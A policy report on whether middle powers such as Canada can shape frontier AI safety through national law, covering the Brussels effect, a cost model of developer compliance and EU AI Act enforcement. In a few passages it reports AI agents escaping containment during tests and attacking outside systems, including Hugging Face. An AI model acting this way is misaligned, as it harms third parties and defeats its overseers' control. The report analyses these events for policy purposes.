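# Can middle powers make frontier AI safer through national regulation?

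## Middle powers, frontier developers and the routes of influence

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, from drafting contracts to writing software, and other companies build products on top of them. A handful of firms, known in AI policy as frontier developers, train the most capable models. Nearly all of these firms are in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind, and they publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Most other countries use these firms' models.

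Frontier AI models bring risks to the countries where they are used, as well as those where they are developed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A government in Ottawa or Nairobi faces those risks but has no direct say in how a company in San Francisco trains its next model. The question is whether it can gain one by passing laws at home.

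Middle powers cannot realistically catch up with the United States and China in frontier AI. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites an estimate that American private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and expects five US companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, concludes that no other state is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. Foreign users also cannot count on access to American models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

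### What "middle power" means

The term "middle power" is partly a Canadian invention. Robertson and Carr recount in *Is anyone a middle power?* (2023) that Canada and Australia wanted a part in postwar decisions as the Second World War ended. During the negotiations over the United Nations, Canadian officials proposed the term to describe states that were not great powers but did contribute to peace and stability. The two countries hoped for representation on the Security Council and did not get it, but the term remained in use.

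Scholars have since defined a middle power in four ways: by its role in international bodies, by its rank in economic or military size, by its behaviour (chiefly a habit of working through multilateral institutions), or by whether it calls itself one. Rank matches the term's usage poorly, though it seems the most objective of the four. Canada and Australia generally come between 8th and 15th of 195 states, well above the middle, and Russia, Brazil and Iran rank near them but are almost never called middle powers. Robertson and Carr examined six states that call themselves middle powers, including Canada, found that middle-power theory no longer helped to distinguish or interpret them, and recommended that scholars retire the concept.

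Politicians still use the term "middle power". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, built his January 2026 speech in Davos around it. He said middle powers must act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the ...", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Davos 2026* (2026). Two days later, Kirton (2026) objected in *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World* that Canada ranks higher than Carney had claimed.

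Writers on AI policy mostly avoid this dispute because they care about whether a country has a frontier developer, which the older definitions ignore. An earlier usage covered only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers among the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

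This report uses nearly the same definition, with one addition. A middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, supplier, rule-maker or diplomatic actor. Counting suppliers brings in the Netherlands, which is not one of the twenty but is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

### The boundary cases

The phrase "hosts no frontier developer" is hard to apply without a precise test. Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting none if no developer headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. They took that threshold from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California statute that uses it to define a frontier model.

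Canada comes close to the boundary because of Cohere, a Toronto company that trains and sells its own general-purpose models, though Cohere is below the line on those estimates. It is growing with government help. Carney announced a federal investment of $1.6 billion in the company in the autumn of 2026, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* Cohere also plans to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reports a combined valuation of around $20 billion and twin headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, if regulators approve. The five American companies in the Brookings estimate will spend about $20 billion on capital projects every ten days.

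France's Mistral also trains and releases its own models and also falls below the line. Brookings adds that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, so having Mistral does not free France from American suppliers. South Korea produced eight models in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best from either country.

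One weakness of the test is that its threshold is fixed at 10^26 while the leading models keep growing. Mistral or Cohere could pass it and still be well behind OpenAI. France or Canada would then no longer count as a middle power under the test, although nothing important about its position would have changed. It is safer to treat the number as a rough marker and ask whether a company works at or near the highest capability yet reached.

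The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, started in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014 and Google's Californian parent, Alphabet, now owns it. Schwab and colleagues include the UK among their twenty jurisdictions, which fits their own test only if DeepMind counts as part of the American company. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, also treats the UK as a middle power. That seems right for final decisions, since Alphabet controls the money and can overrule DeepMind. But the UK has a frontier developer's researchers, managers and offices within reach of its courts. Canada has nothing comparable, so anything the UK achieves through that presence is weak evidence for what Canada could do.

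The European Union belongs on the list, although it is not a state, because France and Germany rely on EU law for all their binding statutory duties on general-purpose AI models. The EU also has about 450 million people, compared with roughly 40 million in Canada. A developer that would accept burdensome rules to keep selling in Europe may not do the same for a market a tenth of the size.

### Where a model's safety is decided

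A state's power over a foreign developer comes from what is on its territory. It can set terms for local sales, give orders to companies with an office or assets there, regulate physical sites such as data centres, and impose legal duties on residents. How much influence this gives the state depends on the stage a model has reached.

Training does more than any other stage to determine what a model can do. The developer chooses the data, trains the model and then tunes it to refuse certain requests, and every product built on the model inherits the result. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, and a country that only uses the model controls neither. A state could regulate training directly if the computers or the engineers were on its soil, but few middle powers can count on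 that. A state can still act indirectly, by blocking a sale unless the developer shows how it trained the model. Schwab and colleagues describe frontier developers as companies that a middle power "cannot license or tax". That is about right for the training stage but goes a little far in general, since permission to sell is a kind of licence.

Developers also run most of the testing themselves and decide what the results mean. Several middle powers have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks but usually have no power to punish. In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state runs its own evaluations, and developers take part by agreement. Any government can test a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's consent to get access earlier, or a law that makes early access a condition of selling the model.

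Some accidents happen before a model goes on sale. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A developer may also use a new model inside the company before offering it to anyone. A country that can influence a developer only by regulating sales can do very little about testing or internal use.

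A state's power over sales is strongest at release, when the developer decides who gets the model, when, and with which safeguards. The state can forbid the sale or attach conditions, but their effect depends largely on how the model is released. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can change or cut off the service country by country. Once a company publishes open weights, copies spread and the state no longer has a seller it can hold to any terms. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain. A ban in one country also does not stop the release anywhere else.

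A state has nearly full authority over how AI models are used, because the hospitals, banks, ministries and online platforms that use them are within its borders. Most middle-power rules on general-purpose AI apply at this stage, and they can change behaviour. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues about a recommendation on AI transparency from the national consumer agency, which industry at first resisted; chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. The change was cheap because no developer had to retrain a model, but for the same reason it has little bearing on the dangers of frontier models.

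When something goes wrong, a state can order companies on its territory to report the harm or switch a system off, but the developer decides whether to repair the model or withdraw it worldwide. Governments also lack information at this stage. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires a single company or public body to report only on what it controls, so nobody is responsible for noticing that several models have failed in the same way. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. According to Chatham House, Britain is considering how to use legislation to require companies to report serious incidents.

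### The four routes

A middle power therefore has plenty of authority over use and rather little over training and testing, where developers settle most of what makes a frontier model safe or dangerous. There are four ways it might extend its influence back to those earlier stages:

- It can set market conditions, so that a developer must meet safety duties in order to sell on its territory.
- It can control inputs that developers need, such as chip-making equipment, memory chips, electricity or land for data centres.
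- It can pass a rule before others do and rely on copying by other states to carry that rule into larger markets.
- It can take joint action with other middle powers, so that developers and the US government face a group with common demands.

Each route rests on an assumption that could fail. Conditions on market access work only if developers want the revenue. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that US developers earn a growing share of their revenue from users outside the United States, which makes withdrawal commercially unattractive. But it adds that the June 2026 directive shows a government order can override commercial preference. On inputs, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that American firms depend on. Brookings warns against using these supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers should avoid.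 Copying works only if other governments are willing to adopt a rule and the rule is worth adopting.

Joint action by states requires more than an agreed text, because a joint call puts no duty on developers until it becomes law. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chatham House counts 20 countries and the EU.

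### What would count as success

A law can create a lot of work without making any model safer. The smallest effect is more paperwork. The developer writes a risk assessment or a compliance statement for one market, but trains, tests and releases its models as it would have done anyway. A better effect is more information for governments, such as the results of a test for dangerous capabilities or an early warning that an agent has broken into an outside system. The best effect is a change in how a model is trained, tested or released. The developer might leave hazardous material out of the training data, run a test it would have skipped, or hold a model back until it has better safeguards.

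A government can learn from a safety report if it has engineers who can check the report and officials who can act on it. Another government would learn nothing from the same report if nobody at its ministry could interpret it.

Experts disagree about how far up this scale a national law can get, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that developers can comply with AI rules one market at a time at little cost, because they can keep the trained model identical everywhere and change only the documents around it. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and signatories will follow the code worldwide. Christoph comes closer to this view on frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually force changes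 to the model, provided that regulators spell out the duty early enough. On either view, a law that requires documents will mostly produce documents, but it is unclear what happens when a law requires more.

Signatories to the Paris call for AI safety and security (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026) said they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, Global News reports. The repository could let governments compare models, or it could turn out to be just paperwork. The companies that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, which would change their conduct if they did it. It is not yet clear how anyone will enforce these promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration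 on AI safety and security*.

When a developer changes its conduct after a middle power passes a law, the law may not be the cause. The developer may have already planned the change, or made it to satisfy a larger market. The change may also apply only in that country. If a company switches off a risky feature for Canadian users, Canadians are safer from some kinds of misuse at home, but someone in another country can still use the full model to attack a Canadian power grid.

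## When a foreign developer complies, withdraws or makes a separate version

A developer that sells in Canada can respond to a new Canadian safety law by obeying it everywhere it operates, making a separate version for Canada, no longer selling there, or carrying on as before and risking a penalty. People outside Canada gain protection only if the developer obeys the law everywhere. Since the 1990s, scholars of regulation have studied what leads firms to make that choice, mostly in cases involving cars, chemicals and personal data.

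### The California effect and the Brussels effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the pattern in his book *Trading Up* (1995). Congress had allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's. Vogel called this the California effect. He argued that a large, rich market can pull standards up, whereas many people had expected states to loosen their rules to attract business. One reason he gave was that firms that have already paid to comply would like their competitors to pay too.

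Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied similar reasoning to the European Union in a 2012 article and a later book. Her "Brussels effect" is the spread of a large market's rules abroad, either because firms follow them everywhere (de facto) or because other states enact them (de jure). The de facto kind needs no other government to act. Bradford gave five conditions for it:

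- **Market size.** The market is so valuable that firms would rather accept its rules than lose it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The state has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
- **Strict standards.** The state wants stricter rules than other places have. Otherwise a firm that obeys the strictest rule it faces is obeying someone else's.
- **Inelastic targets.** Firms cannot escape the rule by moving. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes this as a producer's limited ability to divert its activities away from the regulating market.
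- **Non-divisibility.** Separating the supply for one market from the supply for the rest of the world is so difficult or expensive that a firm prefers to apply one standard everywhere.

### Canada against the five conditions

Canada does worst on market size. It produces about 2 percent of the world's economic output, while the EU produces more than a sixth. Canada's share of frontier developers' revenue could be higher than 2 percent, since Canadians are rich and mostly speak English, but no developer appears to publish the figure. Schwab and colleagues rank Canada sixth of nineteen countries on a composite score of national weight in AI governance. The ranking gives some indication of Canada's standing in negotiations but is of very little use for estimating what OpenAI would lose by leaving.

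Canada has people who can test models but no law that makes a developer act on the results. This gap is common. Schwab and colleagues found bodies with a mandate to evaluate AI in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office was due to gain its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. These powers let it demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Canada could legislate for similar powers, though it would also need to pay for the staff.

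Parliament could meet the condition on strictness at any time, but it hasn't yet. Canada doesn't require anyone to report serious AI incidents, and among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A Canadian law would also have to require more than California's does. Senate Bill 53 already requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, so a Canadian law with the same requirements would change little except who receives the documents.

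Canada does better on inelastic targets if it regulates sales, because a developer cannot move its Canadian customers to another country. A law on training that applied only to computers in Canada would be easy to avoid, since the developer could build its next data centre in Texas. Open-weight models are another gap, because Canadians can download them from a host abroad even if the developer does no business in Canada.

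Whether Canada meets the condition of non-divisibility depends on what its law requires, because a developer can file a report in Canada alone but cannot easily train a separate model for Canada.

### A simple model of the choice

The firm's decision is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that each option costs the developer some share of its worldwide profit:

- *c* is the cost of obeying the law everywhere.
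- *k* is the cost of making a separate version, or following a separate procedure, for the one country.
- *s* is the profit lost by leaving the country.
- *f* is the expected penalty for defying the law, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

The firm picks the smallest of the four. The law changes the firm's conduct worldwide only if *c* is smaller than *k*, *s* and *f*.

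In this example, *s* is 2 percent. For a firm that keeps 30 percent of its worldwide turnover as profit, a fine of 3 percent of that turnover costs 10 percent of profit. If the regulator collects the fine two times out of five, *f* is 4 percent. The table applies these values to three possible Canadian laws. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the law requires | *c* | *k* | *s* | *f* | Cheapest choice |
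|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety documents | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% | 4% | Obey everywhere |
| Delay each release in Canada until tests are complete | 3% | 0.06% | 2% | 4% | Delay in Canada only |
| Delay every release worldwide, or sell nothing in Canada | 3% | none | 2% | 4% | Leave Canada |

A Canadian duty to publish a document easily benefits readers in other countries too. Putting the document on a website costs the developer almost nothing, and blocking readers outside Canada would cost slightly more.

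In the second row, holding back a model worldwide would cost the firm 3 percent of its profit. Canada brings in only 2 percent of that profit, so a delay in Canada alone costs about 2 percent of 3 percent, or 0.06 percent. The firm therefore delays the model only in Canada and releases it everywhere else on the original date. It would make the same choice if Canada brought in 20 percent of its profit, because the local delay would cost 0.6 percent, still far less than 3 percent.

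The law in the third row is meant to close that gap by making the right to sell in Canada depend on what the developer does everywhere. This removes the option of a separate version, but the firm leaves, because obeying would mean a 3 percent loss and leaving only a 2 percent loss. Under this law a larger market would help. If *s* were 20 percent, obeying would cost the firm less than leaving. Proposals for several middle powers to pool their markets rest on this reasoning.

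The firm's option to leave also limits what Canada can gain by raising fines. A firm will not pay more than *s* to stay, so an expected penalty of 10 percent has no more effect on its future conduct than one of 3 percent. But if the fine is too small, the firm will keep selling and ignore the law. This would happen in the third row if *f* fell to 0.5 percent because the regulator was slow or based the fine only on Canadian sales.

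### What the model leaves out

If a developer is still losing money, the percentages have to refer to the profit it expects over the coming years, which makes them much less certain. The model also treats the firm's loss from leaving as fixed, but a firm that left would lose Canadian customers to its rivals. Some of those customers have offices in other countries and would want one supplier for all of them, so the firm could lose their business abroad too.

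A company with customers in well over a hundred countries has to consider whether accepting one country's rule will encourage others to add their own. Suppose a Canadian rule costs a developer 0.5 percent of its profit, well below the 2 percent it would lose by leaving. If nine other countries each add a different rule at the same cost, the total reaches 5 percent. The developer may refuse to comply in Canada to discourage the others. It has less reason to refuse if they are likely to adopt the same rule, because it would pay for most of the compliance work only once.

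Regulators have a reason to copy the forms and test methods that others already use. Christoph (2026) makes this case for Europe in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, arguing that firms will prepare compliance documents that other regulators can also use, rather than a package for the EU alone, if doing so costs less than keeping up separate packages. He expects this approach to work best in countries that import AI. Countries with their own AI industries may prefer domestic requirements even if they cost more, and Canada might do so to support Cohere.

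The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. Cutting off a G7 country would make business customers elsewhere worry that they could be next. Openly defying a safety law would also look bad, although it might win the company political support in Washington. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects developers to ask the US administration for help as soon as a foreign rule becomes a real burden. If he is right, *f* is lowest for the rules that would most change what developers do.

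The largest omission is what the country itself loses if a developer withdraws. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that companies with inferior AI may lose business to foreign rivals, that governments without good AI may struggle with a flood of machine-written filings and legal challenges, and that a country is less secure when its attackers have better models than its defenders. Leicht admits that all of this is uncertain. But a developer that thinks its withdrawal would hurt Canada more than itself may doubt that Canada would ever enforce the law. Canada's threat to enforce it is more believable against a single developer whose competitors are willing to stay, since Canadians could then switch to another frontier model.

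### Which duties can stop at the border

A frontier safety law usually contains several duties, and a developer can confine some of them to one country much more easily than others.

**Incident reports** are the easiest requirement to meet, because the company sends a report to Ottawa and doesn't have to change the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a signatory has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure and must keep its reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A firm that already does this for Brussels could send a similar report to Canada with little extra work. How much Canada learned would depend on the scope of the duty. If it covered only harm inside Canada, the company wouldn't have to report an agent that broke out of a test in California.

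Published safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can read them, so people in other countries benefit without any extra effort from the developer. But many of these documents already exist. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the EU code with documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety measures. A duty to publish is easy to meet, partly because companies would often be repeating what they have already written voluntarily. The comparison covers only what companies wrote, so it cannot show whether they kept to it.

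If a **pre-release test** for a Canadian regulator finds a dangerous capability, that capability is dangerous in Brazil too, and a developer that learns of it may fix it for everybody. But the developer can easily confine the waiting period to Canada, as the second row of the table showed. If it releases the model in the United States first, the Canadian test comes before only the Canadian release.

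Regulators could also save developers from repeating tests. Christoph proposes a standard summary that states which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out its capabilities, which statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use it to decide whether to accept the result.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down certain requests. Training a separate version for Canada would require the developer to test, update and run two models. A developer would more likely keep one model and add a filter that checks requests from Canadian accounts. The filter would satisfy a rule about what Canadians can obtain, but it would not affect requests from elsewhere. If a developer releases a model's weights, everyone downloads the same file, so the developer cannot filter by country, and users can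 often train the refusals away.

**Protection of model weights** is much harder to limit to one country. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. Guarding only the copies that serve Canada would be pointless, because a thief needs just one copy and could take it from elsewhere. If a Canadian law covers only copies stored in Canada, the developer can keep none there and serve Canadians from data centres in the United States. If the law makes proper security for every copy a condition of sale, the developer must either improve security everywhere or give up its Canadian sales.

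**Limits on training** are the hardest to apply in only one country, because a second frontier training run for a market of 40 million people would cost far more than the market is worth. The developer's response depends on how much the limit would cost it. Leaving a small set of hazardous biology papers out of the training data might cost little, and the developer could well do it for every user. A cap on computing power would make the product worse everywhere, and no developer would accept that to keep 2 percent of its profit. Instead of leaving Canada entirely, the developer can also keep selling its older models there and withhold only the new one, which would lose it some Canadian customers but not all.

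Canada would therefore do best to impose duties that place little burden on the developer and are hard to confine to one country. These could include running a particular test, removing some hazardous data and fixing a known security weakness, but not long delays or limits on model size.

### Do safety measures travel with the model?

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about how far this reasoning applies to the EU. Christoph expects developers to change only the documents from one market to the next, while Iradukunda expects the safety measures in the EU's code to apply wherever the model is offered.

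Christoph's argument, from an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, rests on a contrast with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law and the best-known case of the Brussels effect in technology. To comply with the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data. After that, keeping a weaker system for other countries made no economic sense. With AI, most of the cost is in building the model, and a second set of documents adds little.

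Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, and Iradukunda in effect argues that this exception covers most of what matters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives this argument some support. It ties risk assessment and reduction to the whole life of a model and does not make signatories repeat an assessment that is still valid, so one good assessment can be used for a long time and in many places.

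Leicht largely agrees with Iradukunda about the engineering. He says that developing wholly separate AI products for one market is infeasible, so conditions on market entry become rules about development. But his conclusion is more pessimistic, because he doubts that the EU would enforce such rules against American companies once the rules became expensive.

Much of the disagreement disappears when duties are considered separately. Christoph is right about reports and disclosures, and Iradukunda is right about security and training data. For the duties in between, such as tests and refusals, Iradukunda's argument is incomplete. A measure that applies to the model may still not affect other countries, because the developer can release the model late in Europe, withhold it there or add a filter for European users. The argument is weaker still for Canada, because it depends on developers being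 unwilling to lose the market. If they are willing to lose it, a requirement they cannot confine to one country gives them a reason to withdraw.

### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed early forecast of a Brussels effect for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They judged both kinds of Brussels effect likely for parts of the EU's proposed AI Act and its planned changes to liability law. They also expected the EU to have more influence abroad than either the United States or China. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the Act passed, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

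Brookings has so far been closer to right about whether other governments would copy the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few countries following the Act's model. Some features of the Act may discourage them. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as binding law built around non-binding technical standards, and argues that this combination is not well designed for other countries to copy.

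The forecast about companies is harder to assess. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the EU has postponed some of the Act's most important provisions. Firms have had little reason to change their products worldwide for rules that do not yet apply. The provisions on general-purpose models were added late in the drafting and are a different kind of rule from the rest of the Act, so the success or failure of other provisions is a poor guide to how these will fare. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the Brussels effect is less apparent for AI than it was for online shops and social media.

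Siegmann and Anderljung claimed an effect only for "parts of" the regulation, so they could be right even if other parts have no effect. A fair test would be whether a developer ran an extra evaluation, tightened its security or changed its training because of the EU, and then kept the change for customers everywhere. The developer's published documents alone cannot establish that the EU was the reason, since several companies had described similar measures while the code was still a draft, and California now requires some of the same documents.

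## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has gone further than any other jurisdiction without a frontier developer in regulating the companies that build frontier models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding safety duties on any company that sells general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. The EU can back these duties with a very large market and fines that rise with worldwide turnover. If that doesn't change what OpenAI or Anthropic does, a similar law in Canada probably won't either. The European record is therefore a rough upper limit on what one middle power can achieve by setting conditions on sales, though a smaller country might write a better law or enforce it faster.

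### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the Act sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. California's threshold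 is ten times higher, so the European rule also covers companies some way behind the leaders.

A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, after its model passes the threshold or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify that.

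Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks that come from developing the model.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
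- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Models released under an open licence are still subject to these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models already on sale when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The leading developers have already replaced most of those models, so this exception is shrinking quickly.

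### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how well a developer must guard its model. Independent experts set out these details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company first writes a framework that explains how it will measure risks and how much risk it will accept. For each model, it must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report before selling the model in the EU, and keeps watching for problems afterwards.

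Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the code creates no legal duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get an accepted way to prove that they comply with the AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way.

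OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have all signed the whole code. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer, has also signed, and so has made commitments to the EU that Canadian law does not require. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had already refused to sign when the Commission announced the first 26 signatories. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

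The difference between the Act and the code matters most for outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act requires an evaluation without specifying who must carry it out. The code requires independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case against OpenAI for skipping outside tests than against Meta.

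### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, fine developers, and restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million.

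The Commission would normally use these powers in stages, starting with a request for documents. If the response is inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, then order the developer to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the procedures, including how a developer must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts.

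The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, says they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. The Commission can make a simple request or a more formal one by decision, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that it had not disclosed which kind it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The label may not matter much in practice. Mondaq says that a provider of a general-purpose model risks the maximum fine if it ignores a request, and Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied.

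Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about ten developers of the most advanced models, including some in China, received questions about safety, and about twenty companies received questions about copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq puts the second group at more than thirty companies and reports that they had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. By either count, many companies had failed to publish a fairly simple document a year after the duty to do so took effect.

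The Commission then turned to that summer's accidents. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a hacking test through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. Anthropic reported soon afterwards that its models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that both companies handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

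On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a company can't report information it doesn't have. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with California's law that found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

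As of early December 2026, the only publicly known actions against developers of general-purpose models were requests for information. The Commission had announced no breaches or fines.

Staff shortages could slow the next steps. Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is about four safety staff for each developer that received safety questions. A later AFP report puts the whole office at around 125 (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said this is nowhere near enough. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June (European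 Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could bring in information that companies would rather not report.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in late July and postponed much of the law. The main delay is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for those systems will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the part of the law that matters most for frontier safety, still took effect on the original date.

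The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That percentage is more than twice the maximum for breaking the frontier safety duties.

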